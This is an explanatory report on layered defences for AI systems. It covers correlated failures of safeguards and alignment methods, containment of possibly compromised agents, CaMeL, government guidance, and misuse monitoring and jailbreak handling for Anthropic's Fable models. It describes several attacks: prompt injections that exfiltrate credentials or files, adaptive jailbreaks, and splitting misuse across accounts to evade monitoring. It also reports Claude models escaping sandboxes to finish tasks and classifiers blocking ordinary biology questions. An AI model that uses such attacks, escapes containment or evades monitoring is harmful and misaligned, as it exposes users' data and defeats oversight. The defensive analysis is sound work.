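- Some actions are hard for any judge to recognize. This shared difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the judges' extra joint misses, depending on how one estimates it. The data can't show whether the rest comes from something similar in how the models work.

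Yang also helped to develop the rule layer, though the published verdicts let others check most of the calculations.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did test an attacker that adapts. They put seven safeguards around a small language model from 2023 and had a program optimize prompts against each safeguard for 100 harmful requests. Some requests are easier to get answered than others, which would make any two safeguards appear to fail together. To measure this effect, they ran the attack twice on the model without safeguards. The two runs succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a measurably higher correlation. The difficulty of the requests may therefore be enough to explain why the safeguards' failures overlapped.

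The most effective safeguard was a separate classifier trained to recognize harmful content, which cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%. Another safeguard lowered it only to 65%, and the other five had no measurable effect. Against a different kind of attacker with a thirtieth of the search budget, the classifier let through 19% of attacks. In one test, all the safeguards together refused 83% of harmless prompts, more than the 60% predicted from their separate results.

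### One model that builds, defends and tests

The same overlap can affect software development. A company may now use one family of models to write its code, review the code for weaknesses and attack the finished program. Ghanem argues that the three roles then share blind spots. A model that tends to write a flawed pattern because the pattern was common in its training data is also likely to accept it in review and not test for it. Hiring a separate firm to test the program doesn't help if that firm uses the same model.

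Ghanem proposes to measure this by comparing how often the tester misses the builder's flaws with how often it misses flaws from elsewhere. Suppose a coding model puts a flaw in 10% of the functions it writes, and the testing model misses 20% of flaws in general but 50% of the coding model's flaws. The ratio is 2.5, and 5% of functions go out with an undetected flaw, compared with 2% if the two models' failures were independent.

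Nobody has measured this across all three roles, and Ghanem presents it as a hypothesis. The closest evidence comes from a repeat of Knight and Leveson's experiment in which AI coding agents wrote 48 versions of a program from the original specification. Letting three versions vote reduced the average number of failures roughly threefold, from about 387 to 131. In earlier experiments with human programmers, the gains ranged from twofold to about 19-fold, so the AI result falls within that range.

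Testing may also share a source with training. OpenAI built a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, and used the injections it produced to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI continued this approach for GPT-6 Astra, whose 99.79% score comes from tests that also use GPT-Red. If GPT-Red never produces some type of injection, the training will lack it and the tests will not reveal the gap. OpenAI partly addresses this by also having an outside company, Gray Swan, test the model.

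Ghanem points out that a reviewer needs to differ from the builder, whether the builder is a person or a model. Human programmers and reviewers share blind spots too, as Ghanem accepts, since they have read the same textbooks. But a person is likely to differ more from a coding model than a second model does. That advantage shrinks if the person reads the model's verdict before forming an opinion.

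Conventional testing tools are another answer. A fuzzer detects crashes no matter who wrote the code, so it doesn't depend on the model's judgment of what looks normal. But the pump firm's software won't crash if it correctly carries out a rule that pays the wrong supplier, so someone who knows what the firm intended has to notice that the rule is wrong.

AI testers are also useful in practice. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the American military's research agency, in which automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 artificial flaws and 18 real ones that were previously unknown. The competition didn't measure how well a model finds flaws that a similar model has written, which is the case in dispute.

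### Do alignment methods fail together?

Alignment methods aim to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Dung and Mai apply the reasoning about overlapping layers to these methods. Their argument has four steps:

1. No single method is reliable enough to prevent a catastrophe, so developers must combine several.
2. Each method has failure modes, conditions under which it has a significant chance of failing.
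3. The methods in common use have most of their failure modes in common.
4. If one of these conditions arises, several methods may fail together, so the risk is higher than the number of methods suggests.

The support for step 3 is an analysis of seven methods under seven conditions. In the first condition, developers refuse to spend more or accept worse performance for safety. In the second, capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly. In the next three, a model starts early in training to fake agreement with its developers' goals, models collude, or training on one narrow bad task makes a model misbehave broadly. In the sixth, checking an answer is not much easier than producing it, and in the seventh, good behavior in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

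| Method | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | A model does the rating, guided by written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue in front of a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
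| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker models, and the results train a stronger one | 2, or 4 counting two more risks that their text mentions |

The first three methods share five conditions. This is the most convincing part of the argument, because all three use feedback to adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities. Dung and Mai note that these are also the cheap methods. Scientist AI and iterated amplification avoid most of the shared conditions, but they reduce performance or require more human labor, which competing companies are unlikely to accept.

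The counts are a poor guide to how likely a joint failure is. Two methods that share six rare conditions could fail together less often than two that share a single condition that is nearly certain to arise. The counts also depend on how the conditions are listed, since splitting one condition into two would change every total. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and accept that new evidence may overturn parts of it.

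They also leave out monitoring, safety testing and controls outside the model, which they consider promising additions because these measures work differently. For example, the pump firm's list of approved accounts blocks a payment to a stranger whether the agent has bad goals or has misread an email. A stack that includes such controls may overlap much less than the table suggests.

It is also doubtful whether training methods are layers in the usual sense. A developer who uses both RLHF and weak-to-strong generalization is training a single model, so an attack that gets past that training does not meet a second check. This objection makes the conclusion more worrying, because adding training methods may not add any layers.

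The most hopeful exception is the combination of debate and representation engineering. Debate is meant to expose a model that fakes agreement, while representation engineering might miss such a model but should withstand most of the conditions that threaten debate. Only one condition clearly threatens both, which is good behavior that doesn't carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them, though they knew of no highly capable general model trained with debate.

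## Containing AI agents that may be compromised

The pump firm can assume that an attacker will sometimes control what its payment agent tries to do, and so limit all of the agent's access as strictly as the list of approved accounts limits its payments.

Least privilege, zero trust and assume breach all apply to an AI agent that acts through tools, such as a mailbox or a payment system. Under least privilege, an agent that pays invoices can read the invoice mailbox but can't open payroll. Under zero trust, a policy enforcement point checks each tool call, however recently the agent logged in. A firm that assumes breach keeps the agent's logs where the agent can't alter them, and makes sure staff can cut the agent off and undo its work.

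Identity checks alone do little against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent still presents its own valid credentials. Malware on an engineer's laptop can similarly operate under the engineer's credentials while the laptop passes its security checks. The firm's protection therefore depends mostly on how tightly it limits what the agent's credentials can access.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes how the company applied these ideas to its own agents. Anthropic sells the products and chose which incidents to describe, but the account is frank about what went wrong. The company's developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to allow a year earlier.

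Anthropic's rule is to first limit what an agent can access, then shape how the model tends to behave. The danger may come from a careless or malicious user, an outside attacker, or the model itself. Claude models have escaped a sandbox just to finish a task. Access limits work the same way in all three cases. For example, if a password never enters the agent's environment, the agent can't leak it.

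### Approval fatigue

Claude Code, an agent for programmers, runs on the user's own computer. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew.

The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because if one request in 100 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. But a programmer who gets 100 requests a day and studies each for 20 seconds spends 33 minutes, nearly all on harmless requests. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, compares these repeated requests to the login prompts that attackers keep sending until someone presses "approve".

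Anthropic responded with a sandbox, in which the operating system lets the agent write only inside the project folder and blocks network access by default. The agent no longer has to ask before acting within those limits. Permission prompts fell by 84%, which would reduce a programmer's 100 prompts a day to 16. That figure doesn't show whether users examine the remaining prompts more carefully.

Experienced users approve an agent's requests automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They let it work and step in when it goes off course. Stepping in depends on noticing the problem, which gets harder as the agent's commands grow more complex or when one person runs several agents.

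A classifier can make some of the decisions instead. In Claude Code's "auto mode", it catches about 83% of overeager actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, and blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If an agent issued 10,000 commands, 20 of them overeager, the classifier would miss about three of the 20 and block about 40 harmless commands. Anthropic treats it as a layer inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one.

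### Three isolation designs

Anthropic isolates its three agent products differently.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What a compromised agent can damage | What the user has to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files from that session | Nothing |
| Claude Code, for programmers | The user's computer, inside a sandbox | The project folder | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
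| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The folders that the user shares | Which folders to share |

The designs differ partly because their users have different skills. A programmer can usually tell what a command will do, but an office worker often can't, so Cowork has a fixed boundary that doesn't depend on anyone reading commands. Its virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, can access only the shared folders, and the user's passwords stay outside it. Users can also share a folder as read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them.

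In Cowork's first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine. If the machine failed to start, the product was unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent's control program outside and ran only code inside. The company says this hardly affected security, because the virtual machine still restricts the code. Anthropic also moved out the local connectors, which link the agent to other software on the computer. These now run like any other installed program, so the damage a compromised agent could do depends partly on which connectors an administrator allows.

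Training and classifiers form the second line of defense. On a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, succeeded about 0.1% of the time on one try and 5 to 6% of the time within 100 tries that adapted to its responses. A 0.1% chance per try would give 9.5% over 100 independent tries. If a dozen attackers each made 100 adaptive tries, and their results were independent, at least one would still succeed about half the time.

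### Where the containment failed

| Failure | What failed | What could have held | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An employee ran a prompt from a phishing email | The model's resistance to malicious instructions | Limits on outgoing traffic and on access to stored credentials | It names these limits as the defense but no specific change to the product |
| Files left through an approved domain | The list of allowed destinations | A check on whose account would receive the files | It added a check for the session's own token |
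| Customers' EDR couldn't see inside Cowork | Monitoring | A live feed of events from inside the virtual machine | It let administrators export event logs afterward |
| Claude Code acted on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project | The order of the checks | Asking the user first | It postponed reading the settings until the user agrees |

The phishing case was an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher persuaded a colleague to run Claude Code with a pasted prompt that looked like routine work but contained an instruction to send out cloud credentials. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs.

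That is a miss rate of 96%, compared with 0.1% on the benchmark. Anthropic explains that its model defenses judge actions against the user's intentions, so they had nothing unusual to detect when the user supplied the instructions. Premise A, that every attack must pass every layer, failed because the attack bypassed the defense that the benchmark measures. A block on outgoing traffic would have stopped the attack regardless of who wrote the prompt.

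An outside report revealed a flaw in Cowork's list of approved domains. Cowork could send data only to listed addresses, but Anthropic's service had to be on the list for the product to work. Instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The attack did not have to break out of the virtual machine or bypass the list, because the list checked only the destination. Okta had protected its data in the Drift theft by requiring both an approved address and a valid token. Anthropic's fix similarly adds a second check. A proxy inside the virtual machine now rejects any request to the service that lacks the token issued for that session.

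The monitoring problem violates premise E, that a new layer adds no weakness. The isolation that contains the agent also prevents the customer's endpoint detection and response (EDR) software from monitoring activity inside the virtual machine, which appears to it as a single opaque process. Anthropic concedes that exported logs are no substitute for live monitoring. If a firm collects the logs once a day, an intruder could be active for most of a day before anyone could notice.

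Anthropic concludes that established components such as virtual machine software held, while the parts it had built itself failed. Established components are plausibly more reliable in general, because attackers have tested them for years, but a handful of incidents can't prove it.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

Anthropic's boundaries limit what a hijacked agent can do. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design meant to keep untrusted text from redirecting the agent in the first place.

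Other companies' products face this danger as well as Anthropic's. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could lead the assistant to expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The flaw has a patch, but Copilot and assistants like it still have to read emails from strangers.

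CaMeL uses two models and an ordinary program, as *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, explains. Suppose the clerk asks the payment agent to pay the invoice that a valve supplier emailed today:

1. A planning model sees the clerk's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: find the email, extract the amount and account number, make the payment.
2. An interpreter, a conventional program, runs the plan and makes all the tool calls.
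3. A second model, in quarantine, reads the email and returns the amount and the account number. It can't give the planning model instructions.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

If the email also contains an instruction to send out the customer list, the agent doesn't carry it out, because the plan has no such step and the planning model never receives the instruction. This restores some of the separation between instructions and data that parameterized queries gave databases.

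The labels help stop a different attack, in which the email contains a criminal's account number and the second model extracts it. The plan is still correct, but the account number it uses is false. Because the label shows that the number came from an email, a policy can block payment to any account number that doesn't come from the firm's own supplier records.

Labels can also restrict an agent more precisely than a sandbox. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow the email tool but block a message containing payroll data if the recipient isn't permitted to read that data.

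The protection makes the agent less useful for some work. The planning model has to choose the steps before the email is read, which suits "pay this invoice" but not "do whatever this customer asks". For the second request, the firm must either let the email influence the plan, which brings back the danger, or have a person read it and give a narrower instruction. Someone also has to write the policies. A strict policy would block payment to a genuine supplier that has changed banks, and if the clerk has to approve every such exception, approval fatigue returns.

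*Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that Python features such as flexible data types make it hard to analyze a plan before running it, which makes it hard to give strong guarantees about where data will flow. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, to verify plans in advance.

CaMeL also can't verify that permitted data are true. If the supplier's email contains an invoice for $9,000 when only $6,000 is owed, and the policy allows amounts from invoices, the agent will pay $9,000.

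### What governments advise

On May 1, 2026, six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), led by the Australian agency, advises organizations to manage agents within their existing security programs rather than as a separate discipline.

One of its hypothetical examples resembles the pump firm. An organization gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker who compromises a minor tool that the agent uses can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent did everything. In another example, a user asks an agent that installs patches to also "clean up" the firewall logs, and the agent deletes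 them because its permissions allow it.

The recommended controls would limit both cases:

- Give each agent its own identity, with the fewest permissions its task requires.
- Check authorization at a central decision point for every request.
- Issue credentials that expire when the job is done.
- Deny agents write access to logs, and hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.
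- Require human approval for high-impact actions, and let the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions those are.

ASD's ACSC and its partners also say organizations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Anthropic's developers already use them for much more than this. The guidance also includes rules for high-stakes actions, which suggests the agencies don't expect everyone to follow the advice. It makes sense for a firm like the pump maker, which has no team to build and test isolation. It is harder to apply where the valuable work is sensitive, as in software development.

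In October, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA went further with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The agencies now call such systems "super intelligence." The guidance covers control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls. Following a prompt injection doesn't count as a control incident, because an attacker instructed the agent.

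Containing an agent that may be compromised applies the "assume breach" principle, with the agent itself treated as the possible intruder. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". Operators should use disposable infrastructure where possible, route network traffic through a monitored gateway that allows only a short list of destinations, and be able to stop an agent quickly. After an incident, they should verify and strengthen the containment before letting the agent resume. The Hugging Face incident in July shows why this advice is needed.

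### Whose identity an agent uses

Many people give an agent their own login. If a clerk does this, the firm's records attribute the agent's payments to the clerk, and the agent can do everything the clerk can. NIST advises giving agents their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the person or system that operates them. It also warns against long-lived keys, which anyone who obtains them can use, as the thefts from Drift's customers showed.

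Giving an agent its own identity creates a different risk. Suppose the payment agent can open invoices, payments and supplier contracts, while the clerk can open invoices, payments and the order system. If the agent uses only its own permissions, the clerk can ask it for a contract the clerk isn't allowed to see. If it uses the clerk's permissions instead, a hijacked agent can get into the order system. Limiting the agent to what both are allowed to open, in this case invoices and payments, prevents both problems.

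Anthropic expects that agents will eventually combine an identity of their own with one inherited from the user. Cowork already gives each session a token with limited rights, which the company can revoke without locking out the user.

NIST is still working on a general answer. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a demonstration project and asked for comments, including on how to establish least privilege for an agent whose necessary actions nobody can fully predict. The initial project would cover agents inside an organization, where the organization has more control, and exclude agents from untrusted outside sources.

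The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page of the responsible NIST center, summarizes the comments and still invites more. The demonstration is still being planned. NIST has made more progress on the credentials themselves, and in September it announced final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse (NIST, 2026).

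### How much access to give

Removing all of an agent's access would make it safe but useless. Suppose the pump firm's clerk costs $40 an hour and works 250 days a year. Suppose also that an attacker has a 1% chance of hijacking the agent in any year and then takes as much as possible, and that the firm notices after one day.

| What the agent may do | Value of the clerk's time saved per year | Most the attacker can take | Average yearly loss |
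|---|---|---|---|
| Draft payments for the clerk to send | $20,000 | $0, if the clerk checks every draft | $0 |
| Pay approved accounts, up to $20,000 a day | $50,000 | $20,000 | $200 |
| Pay anyone any amount | $60,000 | $3 million | $30,000 |

The middle option is best here because it provides most of the benefit and its limits hold even if the model is completely deceived. If a better model reduced the chance of a hijack to 0.1%, the average loss in the last row would fall to $3,000 and full access would become the most profitable choice, but a single hijack could still bankrupt the firm. Anthropic describes the same pressure, in which safer models make failures less likely while wider access increases the possible damage. A firm should therefore set a maximum loss it can survive before it compares averages.

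Limits on access leave three gaps. The first is that any permitted channel can carry something its owner did not intend. After the approved-domain incident, Anthropic began to treat each entry on its list as permission to use every function available there, rather than as a safe destination. The pump firm can't remove email from an agent that answers suppliers, but it can restrict whom the agent emails and deny it access to payroll data.

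The second gap is harm that the permissions allow. An agent that may edit a folder can ruin every file in it, and one that may pay approved suppliers can pay the same invoice twice. Logs may not help either. Anthropic notes that after a malicious document has steered an agent into sending out data, the log contains only a successful, authorized request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect tool outputs before the model reads them, although this slows the agent and misses some attacks.

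The boundaries may also have flaws. Anthropic says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are also better at finding ways around restrictions. A new model may escape a sandbox that held earlier ones, so an operator has to test the sandbox again with each new model.

Recovery is harder if the agent's memory persists between sessions. Closing a temporary container deletes its files, including any malicious instructions in them. But malicious instructions saved in persistent memory may survive a restart, as a backdoor does, and load again each time the agent starts. The firm then has to clean or restore the memory as well as revoke the agent's token.

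Some harm is easier to reverse than to prevent. The six agencies advise putting reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices for agents mature. The pump firm could hold each of the agent's payments for a day before the bank sends it. This would give the clerk time to cancel a duplicate, and suppliers who give 30 days' credit would hardly notice the delay.

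## Detecting and answering misuse of AI models

An AI company can't take back an answer that a user has received, whereas the pump firm can cancel a payment that its bank is still holding. Suppose a criminal opens an account with an AI company, asks for a working exploit for the pump firm's VPN, and gets one. The criminal is a paying customer who hasn't hijacked the model or stolen a password, and the damage will happen on computers that the AI company never sees.

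This leaves the provider with fewer chances to intervene than a firm has after an intrusion. An intruder on the clerk's laptop still has to reach payroll, and EDR may detect the lateral movement. A misuser who needs only one answer needs no further steps once the model provides it, and closing the account afterward doesn't take back what the criminal has read.

A serious misuser usually needs many answers, though. Suppose each harmful request has a 2% chance of leading the provider to close the account. Someone who needs one answer has a 98% chance of getting it, but the chance of getting every answer falls to 45% for someone who needs 40 and 2% for someone who needs 200. Under Schwartau's time-based rule, the protection time is then the length of the whole project, so the provider has that long to detect the misuse and respond.

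### What counts as a breach

A jailbreak can get past a safeguard without giving the user anything dangerous, so Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) grades jailbreaks by what they unlock. Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026, blocks clearly dangerous requests, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. It also blocks ambiguous requests and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. A minor jailbreak gets the model to answer a request in the safety margin, or sometimes an ambiguous one. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behavior, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them.

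Because of the margin, a bypass can serve as a warning to the company before any harm occurs. But the company both sets the margin and judges how serious each bypass was, and it has a commercial interest in that judgment.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

A provider's outermost layer of defense is deciding who may use what. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organizations must apply for Mythos. For security work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access beyond the ordinary one.

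| Access | Who can get it | Security work it allows | Most users per organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Any customer | Reviewing code, patching known flaws, sorting alerts | No limit |
| Defense | Verified organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | No default limit |
| Red Team | Organizations whose staff test systems by attacking them | Authorized attacks, writing exploits | 75 |
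| Specialized | Organizations that test critical systems such as power grids | Research into the most severe techniques | 25 |

These access levels apply least privilege to users. The pump firm's IT staff need only ordinary access, while a company that tests the firm's defenses might need Red Team access. Anthropic says that even an approved company should give most of its employees no special access. Anthropic forbids extortion, mass destruction of data and several other uses at every level, and it can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

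An attacker who steals a vetted customer's login gets the same access as the customer. A stolen session creates the same problem for zero trust. Applicants for Defense access must therefore use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, which let programs use the model, at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, their authentication must also resist phishing, and long-lived keys will stop working. Red Team applicants must run background checks and control their outgoing network traffic.

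The company's software enforces the rules on keys, but applicants themselves vouch for the other controls, and may be as optimistic about them as firms filling in insurance questionnaires.

Much of the burden of these safeguards falls on honest users. Anthropic aims to decide applications for its Red Team access level within two weeks but is taking longer because of demand, and independent testers can't apply for that level as individuals. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some legitimate researchers. OpenAI offers selected institutions a less restricted service for biology.

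### Refusals, classifiers and false alarms

Within each level of access, the next layer is the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller models, then check the request and the answer. If a classifier flags either one, the provider can block the answer even if the main model did not decline the request.

When Fable 5's classifiers detect possible misuse, a weaker model answers instead in most applications, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. The fallback makes false alarms less disruptive, so Anthropic can set the classifiers more strictly than it could if every alarm led to a refusal.

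A provider can't treat every alarm as proof of misuse. Suppose it has a million sessions a day, of which 100 involve serious misuse, and its classifiers flag 4% of all sessions. Even if they flag all 100, 399 of every 400 alarms will be for sessions without serious misuse.

SC Media describes a two-stage design in which Anthropic first screens the model's internal activity for signs of misuse and then applies a classifier. If the second stage checks only what the first has flagged, the design reduces false alarms but misses more harmful requests. Suppose each stage independently misses 5% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones. Together they would flag 0.25% of harmless requests but miss 9.75% of harmful ones, because a request that passes either stage gets an answer. If either stage could block a request alone, they would instead miss 0.25% of harmful requests and flag 9.75% of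 harmless ones. A provider that lists two classifiers may therefore have a weaker barrier than either would provide alone, depending on how it has connected them.

The early tests of Fable 5 were favorable. One outside partner found that it complied with no harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. Outside testers working for rewards found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. But if skilled people find such jailbreaks at a steady rate, that result is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one per 330 hours or so. At $100 an hour, a jailbreak would then cost about $33,000, which a criminal group could afford. Britain's AISI also made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief first test.

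Researchers have defeated stacked safeguards one layer at a time, so the number of layers is a poor guide to how long the safeguards will hold. Anthropic doubts that anyone can prevent universal jailbreaks completely. Its stated goal is to make them slow and resource-intensive enough to detect before people use them at scale.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release this kind of model publicly. The company says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch. It also accepted many more false alarms.

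Safeguards against biological misuse can also block many harmless requests. Harmless and harmful projects sometimes begin with the same work. Researchers developed the blood pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Fable 5 therefore launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic rewrote its classifier's rules with advice from experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in tests. The company says the new classifier still generally catches dangerous requests, but without miss rates from before and after the change, outsiders can't tell whether it weakened protection.

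Users also object to safeguards they can't see. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable 5 at first restricted some requests about developing advanced language models without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic, but it apologized and made the restrictions visible. Hiding a restriction gives attackers less to learn from, but it also means honest developers can't tell whether a poor answer comes from the model's limits or the company's policy.

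### Thirty days of conversations

A classifier that examines one conversation at a time can miss a plan spread over several. An attacker might use one account to ask how a certain VPN records logins, another to get help with a program that tests passwords, and a third to request a polite reminder about an invoice for pump valves. Each request has an innocent explanation, so the provider would have to compare all three to become suspicious.

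The misuser in the earlier example needs 200 answers and has a 2% chance of losing the account at each request. If this person makes ten requests from each of 20 accounts, they would lose three or four accounts on average and keep the rest. If the provider can link the accounts and close them all at the first detection, the chance of getting all 200 answers falls back to 2%. Closing accounts is therefore a weak layer unless monitoring can link them.

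To make such links, a provider has to store conversations. Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that a provider can't detect the most sophisticated misuse if it analyzes each exchange separately and then discards it. It adds that some attempts use credentials stolen from business customers, and that these attempts are hard to spot without a record of normal use. Stored conversations also let the company study how a new jailbreak works, which helps it repair its safeguards. Anthropic says that it logs every time a person looks at the data, deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases, and doesn't use it to train models.

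Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* notes that the rule overrode earlier agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. A law firm may have no right to let a supplier's staff read privileged documents, and a drug company has similar duties for safety reports. Some customers would also have had to notify their own clients and change contracts. These objections hold even if the provider never misuses the data, because the monitoring layer adds a weakness of its own by storing a month of conversations that thieves would value.

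Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keeps stored data in the customer's cloud account, under encryption keys that the customer can control. Automated systems search a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. This suits a bank worried about a dishonest employee or a stolen login. It would be of little use if the customer were misusing the model, because the warnings would go to the misuser, so eligibility checks have to cover that case.

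Under the November 2026 rules in Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the default is still to retain data for at least 30 days, so the CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with no retention until the new system is ready. Classifiers still check these customers' traffic in real time, but until then Anthropic lacks the stored record it considers necessary against the most sophisticated misuse. CX Today also reports that OpenAI has announced a rival system, Private Safety Processing, meant to monitor for misuse without keeping customers' prompts and outputs.

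A 30-day window is a compromise. Someone who spreads a project over 90 days, sending one relevant request a day, never has more than a third of it in the window. Mandiant reports that espionage went undetected for a median of 122 days, which suggests that some attackers are that patient. A longer window would catch more of them but expose more of everyone else's conversations.

### The Fable 5 bypass

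Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government restricted it because of a reported jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that officials feared hostile actors could bypass the safeguards.

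The June 12 order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Ireland's health service had similarly shut down healthy systems along with infected ones. A provider with finer access controls could have cut off fewer users. Mythos 5 returned first, to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and Fable 5 followed on July 1.

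Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether such a bypass justified a recall. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. The company later found that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration, which is strong evidence that this particular answer did little harm. The argument for acting before investigating is that nobody knows on the first day how much else a new technique will unlock, and answers given during the investigation can't be taken back.

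To repair the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure is weaker evidence of how well the classifier would block future techniques. Anthropic says that American government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

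Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools can do.
- Breadth: how many different harmful tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily someone else could find or obtain the technique.

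The Amazon technique would score low on capability gain, since weaker models could do the same. It might score higher on ease, because by Anthropic's account it essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Officials who care most about ease could still disagree with a company that cares most about capability gain, but both would know that they disagreed about which criterion matters more.

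Some of what counted as a bypass in June was later permitted. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but still not to write exploits for them. Users of the company's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Some of that drop comes from the new rule, so the classifiers did not necessarily become 60% better at distinguishing legitimate users from attackers.

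### When anyone can download the model

All of these layers except refusal training run on the provider's computers. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, lets others run the model on their own machines.

| Layer | Model on the provider's servers | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Access tiers | The provider decides who gets which safeguards | Anyone with the file has full access |
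| Refusal training | Part of the model, and users can't alter it | Part of the model, but users can remove it |
| Classifiers | Check every exchange | Run only if the user installs them |
| Monitoring | Can compare sessions and accounts | The developer sees nothing |
| Account action | The provider can close accounts | No account exists |
| Repair | Reaches every user at once | Reaches only those who choose the new version |

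A developer can't recall a downloadable model because other people have their own copies. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, but the developer of a downloadable model could only stop offering the file, and anyone who wanted to misuse it would keep their copy. The developer's best opportunity to prevent misuse is therefore before release, by testing the model and deciding whether to publish it.

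The same openness resolves the privacy objection, because a law firm that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to show its documents to any provider. It also lets security researchers study the model without applying for access.

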